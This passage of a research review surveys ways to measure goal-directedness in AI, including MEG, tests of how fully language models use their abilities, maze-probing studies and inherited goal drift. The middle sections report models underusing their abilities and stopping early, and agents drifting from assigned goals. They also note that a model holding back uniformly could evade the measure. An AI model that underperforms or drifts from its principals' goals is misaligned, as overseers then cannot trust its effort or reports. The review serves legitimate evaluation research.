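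At the other extreme, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the target variables include its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. Scoring a language model against the text it produces would therefore tell us little, since even a model that recited the phone book would look extremely goal-directed. *From r to Q* (2024) proves a related result that every language model, including one that chooses words at random, behaves as the formula for Q prescribes for some reward on pieces of text. Orseau and colleagues guard against such made-up goals by penalizing complicated utility functions. MEG instead relies on the evaluator to leave the system's own actions out of the target.

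The score also describes behavior only in the situations that arise. Two policies that differ in a single choice at the start can lead to different parts of the environment and get very different scores. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that this kind of problem remains even if the system is optimal and an observer knows its utility function. They imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work for its usual patients. Some new patients take another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the world fit all the AI's experience equally well. One implies that the first treatment will help 20 percent of the new patients and the second 80 percent, while the other implies 80 percent for the first and 40 percent for the second. An observer therefore can't tell from the AI's past behavior which treatment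 it would choose. Bellot and colleagues also show when an observer can rule out some choices, which is easier if the new condition was already common among the old patients.

MEG also assumes in effect that the system understands its environment, because the calculation uses the environment's real dynamics. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, so it sets a pizza down in traffic. The drone could be pursuing its goal perfectly and still get a low score for delivering pizzas. Levine notes that, as with Dennett's man under the tree, we can't infer both what a system wants and what it believes from its behavior alone.

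To compute MEG, an evaluator must be able to run different policies in the environment, so a record of past behavior isn't enough. The calculation may also be infeasible for large problems, though the CliffWorld experiments ran on a laptop.

### Compared with the causal definition

In an appendix, MacDermott and colleagues list several advantages of MEG over the definition by Kenton and colleagues that inspired it. MEG doesn't depend on which variables someone labels as mechanisms, and researchers can compute it in small environments, whereas MacDermott and colleagues consider the earlier algorithms theoretical. Those algorithms choose utilities from the variables already in the graph, so they would label the cheese itself as a utility. MEG adds a utility to the graph as a hypothesis about the system's mental state, which is closer to Dennett's view.

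The main disadvantage they list is that a MEG score may not carry over to changed conditions. For example, while the cheese is usually on the right, always turning right is the only optimal policy, so the clockwork mouse on the ice gets the maximum score of 0.69, although it isn't an agent under the causal definition.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that computing MEG under interventions might fix this, and in this case it does. Suppose the cheese is usually on the right in half the trials and usually on the left in the other half, and the mice can tell which half they are in. A real mouse that adapts still gets 0.69, but the clockwork mouse now does no better than chance and gets 0. However, the evaluator has to choose which interventions to include, and MEG provides no way to determine which ones matter.

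### The objections of Rajcic and Søgaard

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that MEG gives odd results in some cases and is impossible to compute in others. Their first example is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. They conclude that the definition makes any system goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence.

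The formal results already answer this, because a system that can't affect a utility function gets a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the score but reply that 0 is also the highest possible value in this case, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. That is true only in the sense that none of them provides any evidence of a goal. The example does show that MEG can't detect that a mouse is searching for cheese when the grid has none, so an evaluator would have to add some.

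Their next two cases also score 0. In the first, a stone craves cheese but has only one option, so its maximum score is ln 1 = 0. They accept that the formal results may already cover this case. In the second, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the result depends on whether the mouse's choice "affects" its utility, but the MEG score can be calculated without deciding that. Since both choices lead to the same utility, only one level of success is possible, the most random policy that reaches it is a uniform guess, and every policy scores 0.

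The objection about granularity is harder to answer. We can always add another condition to a description of a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win in under an hour.

Some of these differences are only differences in notation. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that two utility functions mean the same thing when they express the same preferences, however different their numbers are. The proof that rescaling doesn't matter takes care of such cases. (It goes further than they do, since it also gives wanting cheese and wanting to avoid it the same score.)

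Other differences between goals are real, and MEG can detect them if the situations are varied enough. Suppose a mouse always chooses cheddar over an empty square. The goal of getting cheddar and the goal of getting any cheese both score 0.69. Now suppose half the trials offer a choice between cheddar and brie instead. If the mouse always takes the cheddar, the cheddar goal still scores 0.69, but the any-cheese goal scores only 0.35. If it takes each cheese equally often in those trials, the any-cheese goal still scores 0.35, but the cheddar goal drops to 0.13.

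No finite set of trials can separate all possible goals, though, and the unknown-goal version of MEG includes no penalty for complex ones. Adding more detailed goals to the class can raise the score but never lower it. In the second CliffWorld experiment, the researchers computed the optimal policy for a goal region of four squares, but a narrower goal predicted that policy's behavior much better than the true goal did. Someone who relied on the narrower goal might badly mispredict what the policy's designers would build for a different grid. Granularity therefore remains a serious objection to using MEG to identify a goal, but a weaker one to using it to show that behavior is directed toward some goal.

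Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that smell the same cheese and watch each other. What one mouse should do depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing. They argue that this puts cycles into the causal graph, which MEG doesn't allow, and that methods from game theory that can handle such cycles quickly require too much computation.

The formal results answer only part of this. If the mice react to each other's earlier moves, a graph with a separate variable for each moment has no cycle. An evaluator who knows how the second mouse behaves can treat it as part of the first mouse's environment, and a successful bluff would then count as a good way to get cheese. But the score would apply only to an opponent that behaves that way, because the environment changes if the second mouse learns to see through the bluff. MacDermott and colleagues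 prove nothing about goals in this situation, and the objection about cost still applies.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system is no better. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers couldn't tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. This is thin evidence against examining internal states in general. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered a rough map of a grid, including the goal's location, from the internal activity of a language model moving through it.

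Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists, because a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They would prefer to simulate many interacting systems and observe how goal-directed behavior emerges, although they admit that the results would depend on how realistic the simulation was. Their conclusion is closer to the position of MacDermott and colleagues than it sounds, since both hold that a score is relative to the chosen variables. Two evaluators who agree on the environment, the decisions and the utility function will get the same score, and it can be wrong only about things they left out.

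## Goal-directedness measured in language models

When a language model fails at a task, it may lack the ability or may have it and not use it. Measures based on success alone can't distinguish these cases. For example, when the goal is known, the MEG score of MacDermott and colleagues depends only on how much utility a system obtains, so a weak system that uses all its ability may score lower than a strong one that uses only part of its ability.

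Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They test a model separately on each ability that a task requires, predict how well it would do on the task if it used those abilities fully, and compare this prediction with its actual performance.

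### Measuring unused ability

The score is

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random),

where each R is an average result on the task. R_actual is the model's own result, R_random comes from choosing actions at random, and R_full is the best result possible for a system with the model's abilities. A score of 1 means that the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

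Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and random pairs average 15 cm. One model measures blocks well enough to reach 17 cm, and another well enough to reach 17.4 cm. If both build towers that average 16.5 cm, the first scores 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the second 1.5/2.4 = 0.63. The second scores lower because it leaves more of its measuring ability unused.

Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading contains random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, that is 0.8 cm for a single reading and 0.2 cm for the average of 16. There were four tasks:

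- Information gathering: build the tallest tower from two blocks of unknown height.
- Cognitive effort: work out how to divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible.
- Plan and execute: solve the same problem and build the towers step by step. Each action has a 20 percent chance of turning into a random one, and irrelevant excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
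- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

To find R_full for information gathering, the researchers first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower. In each one, they added errors drawn from this record to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and noted their true heights. For the other tasks, they also separately tested how well each model could list possible arrangements, evaluate them, choose the best and build a specified one.

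### What the 2025 models left unused

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since superseded all of them. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 as flagship releases from July 2026.

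Most of the eight models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they too seemed to fall somewhat short on information gathering and the combined task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be, and it did not build the best towers.

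The goal-directedness scores differed from task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness scores on it because they built towers just as well in the full task as in the separate building test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly in the separate test but no better than the other models in the full task, so they scored lower. The models' ranking was roughly the same on all four tasks.

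A larger task also makes for a longer conversation, which can impair a model. The researchers therefore led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they faced the whole task at once, so length doesn't fully explain the shortfall. A lack of encouragement explains little of it either. Gemini 2.0 Flash gathered information better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed far below its predicted best.

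The method relies on models trying harder at small tasks than at large ones. A model that held back equally on both would seem less able than it is, and could still score 1. Low scores are also ambiguous. If developers trained a model to finish quickly, it might stop measuring early in pursuit of speed, a goal the score doesn't cover.

The score measures how fully a system applies its abilities to a goal that someone else specified, so a high score doesn't show that the system is an agent. A short script that measures every block 20 times and stacks the two that look tallest would score about 1, though most people would call it a tool.

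### Do newer models still stop early?

Several 2026 studies address related questions about newer models, but they don't calculate this score. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examines agents that turn people's questions into database queries and can ask the user about anything unclear. The agents often stop asking while ambiguities remain, which closely resembles the 2025 models' reluctance to measure. Forcing them to continue recovers much of the lost performance, although each additional question helps less.

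In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents work in which each item is easy, such as finding files in a code repository that fit a description, and asked for a fixed number of items. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, completed many of the tasks that required 50 items. When the target was 100, they completed only three of nine tasks per condition.

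The study's other experiments suggest that much of this failure came from losing track of progress, although it looks like giving up. In one setup, GPT-5.4 completed 17 percent of the tasks, and about two thirds of its submissions were duplicates. When outside software kept track of what it had already searched and submitted, GPT-5.4 completed 78 percent. Software that only stopped agents from finishing early did not make them reliable on large targets. The score of Everitt and colleagues therefore depends on which abilities the evaluator tests. An evaluator who tests only the ability to find one item would see these failures as a lack of goal-directedness, while one who also tests keeping track would find that the agents lacked that ability.

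Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and the resulting rankings predicted 94 percent of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Zhou and Ackerman told them that if a piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges, which were also language models, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to do well improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and judges preferred the result 77 percent of the time.

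The models could therefore have done better work, but the prospect of an outcome they preferred did not lead them to do it. They may not have believed in the sponsor. However, their work got worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, so they did not ignore the promises altogether. This matters for anyone who attributes desires to models, because a consistent ranking of outcomes may predict a model's choices but not its effort.

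### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues tested a model's behavior and examined its internal activity. They chose OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B because it is small enough to manage but performs well on complex tasks. The model moved one square at a time through grids written out as text, which showed the walls, the goal and its own position. The grids had five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities, from no walls to a maze with no loops. For each of the 30 combinations, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each. They ended a run when it reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest route.

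On the smallest grids, 97 percent of the model's moves were on a shortest route, compared with 79 percent on the largest. The figure was 100 percent on grids without walls and 67 percent in the mazes. The model also became less consistent between runs as the grids got harder. These results don't show whether the model pursued the goal less on harder grids or was less able to reach it, because a system that pursued the goal equally on every grid would also fail more often on the harder ones.

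The researchers then altered the grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, swapping rows with columns, or exchanging the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to success or accuracy. A model that had merely learned to favor certain directions would probably have done worse on some of the altered grids. We would expect this result from a system that moves toward the goal wherever it is, but an ordinary route-finding program would also pass the test.

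In another set of experiments, some grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still reached the goal in 99 percent of runs but picked up the key in 17 percent. Of its moves that were not on a shortest route, 75 percent went toward the key. A third type of grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 percent of these runs, compared with 76 percent on identical grids without a key.

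Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explains at length how keys work and says that the model must pick one up before it can open a door. A random step would also often bring the model closer to the key, which makes the 75 percent figure less striking. If the key is up and to the right, for example, two of the four directions lead closer to it. Still, the bias toward one of two equal routes is hard to explain if the model is pursuing only the stated goal. The bias could come from a weak second goal or from a misreading of the instructions, and the model's behavior on these grids doesn't show which.

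### Looking inside the network

Xu and Rivera made an early attempt to detect goal-directedness from a language model's internal activity. They trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. Some copies received feedback on every word or word fragment of the text, and others on only one or ten chosen at random. They treated sparse feedback as a stand-in for training toward a distant goal. A classifier learned to use the copies' internal activity to tell which kind of feedback they had received, and it still could when the training used a different set of math problems. This shows that the kind of training leaves a trace, but nobody showed that the copies with sparse feedback pursued anything more persistently.

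Arghal and colleagues looked for more specific information by training probes, which are small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted what was in each square of the grid from the activity just before GPT-OSS-20B began to reason about its move. It was right about 70 percent of the time, and up to 76 percent for 11 × 11 grids. A simpler linear probe was right only 39 percent of the time on those grids, so this information is not stored in a simple form. The first probe's maps often marked several neighboring squares as the goal and left out many walls, but the best predictions for the positions of the model and the goal were on average less than two squares off.

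These maps offer a way to distinguish mistaken beliefs from a failure to pursue the goal, because a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the map the model seems to have. The table shows the results by wall density.

| Wall density | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | none to explain |
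| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 58 percent of the wrong moves made sense on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate beliefs, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the model's failures. That conclusion seems too strong. Even on an unrelated map, any given move would be among the best at least a quarter of the time on average, so the 37 percent for mazes is not much evidence. The real grid also predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does at almost every density. If the map captured what the model believed, we would expect the opposite. The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurry map to a single square for the goal and another for the model. Allowing several candidate squares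 makes the decoded map match the moves better than the real grid does, but it also makes matching easier.

After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the maps decoded from its activity fell from 75 to 60 percent. Another probe, which predicted the next ten moves at once, got the first move right 42 percent of the time before reasoning and 66 percent after. But it predicted five or more moves in a row better from the activity before reasoning, when it got the first five right 7 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. Reasoning seems to leave the model's activity with less information about the layout and the longer route, and more about the next step.

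A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. To test whether the model used the map, the researchers replaced some of its activity with activity from a run in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing activity in one layer of the network never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing it in all layers always changed the move, but replacing all the activity related to the grid is close to showing the model a different grid. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the decoded map guides the model's moves.

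### Knowing the better move without making it

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tested the same model (GPT-OSS-20B) and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on harder grids. The grids were only 5 × 5, but the models saw just the adjacent squares and had to remember the rest. GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal on 55 percent of the maps, and in about a third of its runs it alternated between the same moves.

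The researchers trained a linear probe to rank the possible moves by how close each would bring the model to the goal, given what it had seen so far. In 37.5 percent of situations, the probe identified the best move but GPT-OSS-20B chose a worse one. The model chose the best move when the probe did not in only 0.1 percent. By this measure, when the model made an error, the information it needed was almost always available inside it. The same pattern appeared less strongly in a simulated online shop.

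This is direct evidence that a model can have information and fail to use it, which behavior alone could not have shown. It also seems to conflict with the conclusion of Arghal and colleagues that mistaken beliefs explain many errors. The two studies used different grids and different probes. One probe reconstructed a map, from which the researchers worked out the best move, while the other looked for the ranking of moves directly. A model may have the ranking in a usable form even when a probe can recover only a blurry map.

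Luo and colleagues also tried to close the gap by changing the model's internal activity. Pushing it in the direction the probe had identified had little consistent effect. Changes based on how activity naturally differs between better and worse options were more effective. In the shop, they raised the larger Qwen model's average reward from 0.36 to 0.45. This makes it more plausible that the model could use such information, though most of its errors remained.

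*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger causal evidence from programming. The researchers gave a Qwen coding model a list of two to four steps to program and studied its attention heads, the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier text. They could correctly describe the next step from the output of 122 heads over 90 percent of the time, several symbols before the model began to write it. When they inserted this output into a program in another language, the model carried out the same step there about 87 percent of the time. When they changed the information that a larger set of 250 heads took from the instructions, the model switched to a different step in about 94 percent of cases.

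The paper concludes that the model repeatedly rereads the instructions, compares them with what it has written and works on what remains, rather than maintaining an internal goal as it writes. Whether this counts as having a goal depends on whether a goal must be a single lasting state. For predicting the model's behavior, it matters more that the goal stays in the text, where later text can compete with it.

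### From grids to long tasks

In Arghal and colleagues' maze experiments, the prompt states the goal and shows the whole grid before every move, so the model never has to remember what it is doing. The researchers left out grids with hidden squares because GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps and walking into known dead ends. The much stronger GPT-5.1 Thinking did the same. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a model would keep pursuing a goal through days of work.

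Even the ranking of models may change from one task to another. In Luo and colleagues' study, the larger Qwen model reached the goal on 58 percent of the grids and the smaller one on 13 percent. In the online shop, the smaller model earned an average reward of 0.51 and the larger one 0.29, partly because the larger one often browsed until it ran out of steps without buying anything. Everitt and colleagues found a more stable ranking, but all their tasks used the same blocks. They would like to see tests on hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

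A test that starts every run from a clean prompt would miss goal drift that a model inherits partway through a longer task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put models in charge of a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximize profit. Most recent models kept to this goal when other text pressured them to abandon it, but they often continued to drift when they took over from a weaker model that had drifted from the goal.

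GPT-6 Astra was the strongest model on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), completing 37 of its 77 long tasks, which agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* attributes a large part of the difficulty to sustaining productive work, but the overall results don't show whether a model could have done each part of a task it failed. Everitt and colleagues could use a model's measuring errors to predict the best tower it could build, but nobody has a comparable formula for a large software project. Evaluators could instead give the model the parts of a failed project one at a time. If it can do all of them, including keeping track of its progress, a lack of ability becomes a much less likely explanation for the failure.

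## Why the criteria disagree about the same system

Suppose a light comes on to the left or right of a system, and there is always cheese on the same side as the light. The system then moves left or right. In ten trials, five with the light on each side, it always moves toward the light and gets the cheese.

Two different systems could produce this record. A follower has one fixed rule, which is to move toward the light. A learner moves to wherever it expects the cheese to be, and so far that has also been toward the light.

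### Ten trials

The method of Orseau and colleagues gives the same result for this record as for the mouse that always found cheese placed equally often on each side. The record has a probability of 1/11 under the agent description and 1/36 under the device description, which needs one rule for each position of the light. The posterior probability that the system is an agent is therefore 36/47, or about 0.77.

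This doesn't change if the observer considers two goals, getting the cheese and avoiding it. If the system wanted to avoid the cheese, it made the worst move every time, but the formula also gives its moves a probability of 1/11 under that goal, because it treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

The system scores 0.69 nats per decision on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness (MEG), the maximum for a choice between two options. It can't yet be classified under Kenton and colleagues' causal definition, because nobody has changed what the system's moves lead to.

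The follower and the learner get the same results because they made the same moves. But those moves are stronger evidence of a goal under some criteria than others, because the criteria compare the agent description with different alternatives. MEG compares it with random guessing, which would produce this record with probability 1/1,024. The agent description makes the record 93 times as probable. Orseau and colleagues compare the agent description with simple rules, and it makes the record only 3.3 times as probable as those rules do.

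### Moving the cheese

Now suppose the cheese is always on the side away from the light for ten more trials. The follower still moves toward the light and never gets the cheese. The learner notices the change immediately and gets the cheese every time.

The causal definition now counts only the learner as an agent, because the learner changed its policy when its moves began to have different effects and the follower did not.

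Over all 20 trials, the follower moved toward the cheese ten times. The agent description gives this record a probability of 1/(21 × 184,756), or about one in 3.9 million, where 184,756 is the number of ways to choose 10 trials out of 20. With the same two rules as before, the device description gives it a probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The posterior probability that the follower is an agent falls to about 0.00003.

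For the learner, the agent description gives the observed moves a probability of 1/21. The learner moved five times in each direction for each position of the light, and the device description gives that a probability of 1/2,772 for one position and about one in 7.7 million for both. The posterior for the agent description therefore rises to 0.999997. If the learner had needed one failure with each position of the light before it changed direction, the posterior would still be 0.999.

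MEG distinguishes the learner from the follower, as it did the real mouse from the clockwork one. If the two arrangements are equally likely and the systems can detect which one they are in, the learner still scores 0.69 and the follower 0.

| | Follower, 10 trials | Learner, 10 trials | Follower, 20 trials | Learner, 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being an agent | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00003 | 0.999997 |
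| MEG per decision | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Causal definition | no verdict | no verdict | not an agent | agent |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the criteria therefore came from the narrow range of conditions in the first ten trials. All three criteria agree once the record includes trials where the same moves lead to different outcomes than before.

The agreement is less secure for MEG because, unlike the causal definition, it depends on how common the evaluator assumes the reversed arrangement is. The follower scores 0.13 if the reversal occurs in a quarter of trials, 0.37 if it occurs in one in ten, and 0.64 if it occurs in one in a hundred. An evaluator who thinks of the reversal as a rare accident will therefore find the follower almost as goal-directed as the learner.

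### Could the follower have changed its mind?

The follower might have changed its goal, like the triangle that turned from one balloon to another. It might have wanted the cheese for ten trials and then started wanting to avoid it just as the cheese moved.

Allowing for changes of goal can make the follower count as an agent, depending on how easily the observer assumes goals change. Under the rule that Orseau and colleagues used for their switching trajectory, the follower's probability of being an agent rises from 0.00003 to only about 0.08. If the observer instead assumes that the system chooses its goal again whenever the cheese moves, the probability is 0.74.

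More trials can reverse this result. If the experimenter keeps moving the cheese every ten trials, the follower has to switch goals at exactly the right moment each time. Even with goals picked afresh at every move, its probability of being an agent falls to 0.57 after 40 trials, 0.33 after 60 and 0.05 after 100.

### A disagreement that grows with more data

An observer could also explain the follower as an agent by suspecting that it wants to be near the light and never cared about the cheese, and more trials can strengthen this explanation. Suppose the observer considers four equally likely goals: getting the cheese, avoiding it, being near the light and being away from it. After the 20 trials, this observer assigns a probability of 0.74 to the follower being an agent. After 100 trials, half in each arrangement, the probability is 0.93. For an observer who considers only the two cheese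 goals, the same 100 trials reduce that probability to practically zero.

The two observers have seen the same moves and calculated correctly, but they disagree more as they observe more. MEG has the same problem. The follower scores 0 when the target variable is whether it gets the cheese, and 0.69 when the target is whether it is near the light.

The observers could also disagree about what a device can respond to. So far, a device's rule has depended only on the light. If the rule can also depend on where the cheese is relative to the light, a device can reproduce the learner's behavior with four simple rules. The table shows the probability that the system is an agent after 20 trials under each combination of these choices.

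| Goals considered | What a device's rule can depend on | Follower | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese only | Light | 0.00003 | 0.999997 |
| Cheese only | Light and arrangement | 0.0003 | 0.98 |
| Cheese and light | Light | 0.74 | 0.999995 |
| Cheese and light | Light and arrangement | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The two systems in the last row are equally likely to be agents. One always goes to the cheese and the other always goes to the light, and this version of the method doesn't favor either goal.

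### Four choices behind every verdict

Abel and colleagues argue that choices like these are unavoidable because every property in the definition of an agent they start from depends on one. That definition, which draws largely on work by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, says that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behavior to that goal.

**The boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. Software has the same ambiguity. The computer scientist Nan Jiang describes a learning program that uses a neural network to process what it observes. We could count the agent as the whole network plus the program's random number generator, or as only the network's last few layers. Jiang proved that this choice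 can affect important properties, such as which policy is best. Similarly, we could draw the boundary around the follower alone, or include an engineer who would rewire it after the cheese moved, in which case the wider system adapts to the change.

**The source of action.** A bird flapping its wings seems to act, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball doesn't. To say where an action comes from, we have to choose a set of causal variables. If our causal graph contains only the light and the follower's movement, the movement appears to come from the light. If the graph also contains the follower's stored rule, the movement appears to come at least partly from inside the follower. Abel and colleagues base this point on Kenton and colleagues' warning that their own method finds agents only relative to the chosen variables.

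Criteria can disagree about a system because they use different principles to decide which goals count. We can describe anything that produces outputs as if it had a goal. We could say, for instance, that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of keeping it at 20 degrees. Ruling out such goals requires a principle, and there are several to choose from. For example, Jørgensen and colleagues call something a non-trivial agent only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the follower, whose rule never changes, even if we accept that its goal is to be near the light.

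The engineer Lotfi Zadeh pointed out in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so it matters what the system adapts to. The light follower adapts to the light by moving left or right, but it doesn't adapt to a change in what the light means. Whether it is adaptive depends on which changes in behavior we count.

The choice of boundary seems different from the other choices, because two people who draw different boundaries are talking about different objects and need not disagree about anything. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

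For the other three properties, their argument shows less than the word "arbitrary" suggests. For the source of action, for example, they claim only that two plausible choices of variables sometimes lead to opposite verdicts. For other systems, all the plausible choices may lead to the same verdict. In the table above, both systems' probabilities of being an agent depend on the frame. The learner is very probably an agent in every row, while the follower's probability ranges from almost 0 to 0.97, so only the follower's verdict changes with the frame.

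Some choices also suit a purpose better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's criterion could be used to select frames by how well they predict or explain behavior. This would make some choices less arbitrary, but it would not always pick a single frame. In the 20 trials, for example, "it wants to be near the light" and "it moves toward the light" predict the same moves.

### Complete knowledge of behavior

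The two observers could still disagree even if they knew everything about the follower's behavior. McGregor and colleagues proved that an observer with such complete knowledge can interpret any system in terms of goals and beliefs, usually in many ways.

The proof uses a teleo-environment, which combines the surroundings the system supposedly believes it is in with an event that counts as success. An interpretation is allowed if the system's behavior would maximize the chance of at least one success in those surroundings, which can be completely different from the real ones. For any deterministic system, we can imagine surroundings in which a single departure from its actual behavior would make success impossible, so that its behavior is the only optimal one. For example, we could interpret a vending machine as believing that it will never succeed if it gives out a wrong snack.

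Less peculiar interpretations are also hard to exclude. If the follower can see the light but can't detect whether it got the cheese, it might want the cheese and believe that the cheese is always near the light. Its ten misses would give it no reason to change this belief, so its behavior would make sense in both halves of the experiment. The calculations above excluded this interpretation only because they assumed that the system knew where the cheese was.

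Odd interpretations can also remain valid as the system receives more information. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an interpretation makes a system's behavior optimal at the start, an updated version of it makes the rest of the behavior optimal at every later step. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that it also assumes the system hasn't succeeded yet.

They explain this exception with an example. Suppose a system enters environment X if its first step succeeds and environment Y if it fails, but can't tell which one it is in. Only action A would lead to another success in X, and only action B would lead to success in Y. The system should choose B even if it is in X with probability 0.9, because in X it has already achieved its goal. The result doesn't always hold for systems with limited memory, whose best policy may even be partly random.

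Such interpretations are a smaller problem for a test that compares descriptions, like the one by Orseau and colleagues, because the belief that any other snack would mean eternal failure takes at least as long to specify as the vending machine's rule. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework can't yet identify which interpretations are better or more natural, and they doubt that explaining real behavior in terms of such beliefs will often be useful.

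### Different goals or different mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that preferring simple descriptions isn't enough to work out what people want when they often act against their own interests. A related problem is ruling out contrived interpretations, where preferring simple descriptions is an obvious approach.

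One model of a person has two components. A reward function R specifies what the person wants. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skills, mistakes and biases. An observer who knows the person's policy π looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

Without further assumptions, a system's behavior is compatible with every reward function, because there is always a possible planner (the process that turns a reward function into behavior) that ignores the reward function and produces the same behavior. For example, we could say that a man who eats lunch every day hates eating but is extremely bad at avoiding it. Watching him in more situations wouldn't help, because we could explain whatever he did in the same way.

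Armstrong and Mindermann then ask whether the simplest pair is the right one, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. They construct three pairs that fit any policy. Applied to the follower, they are:

- The follower wants nothing, and its planner moves toward the light regardless of what it wants.
- The follower values each move toward the light for its own sake, and its planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
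- The follower dislikes each move toward the light, and its planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Adding a few lines to a program for the policy produces any of these three pairs, so they are at most slightly more complex than the policy. Running any pair's planner on its reward function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. These three are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.

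If we take the planner and reward function we would consider correct, reverse the sign of the reward, and have the planner minimize reward instead of maximizing it, we get the same behavior from a program of about the same length. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or wants its opposite.

This problem also arose in the first ten trials, where getting the cheese and avoiding it each had a probability of 1/11. The observer was 77 percent sure that the system was an agent but had no idea whether it wanted cheese. Assuming that an agent makes the wrong move less than half the time makes getting the cheese 2,047 times as likely as avoiding it, but leaves the 77 percent unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational behavior and cannot come from observation alone. They think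 people must share many of these assumptions, since we often agree about what other people want.

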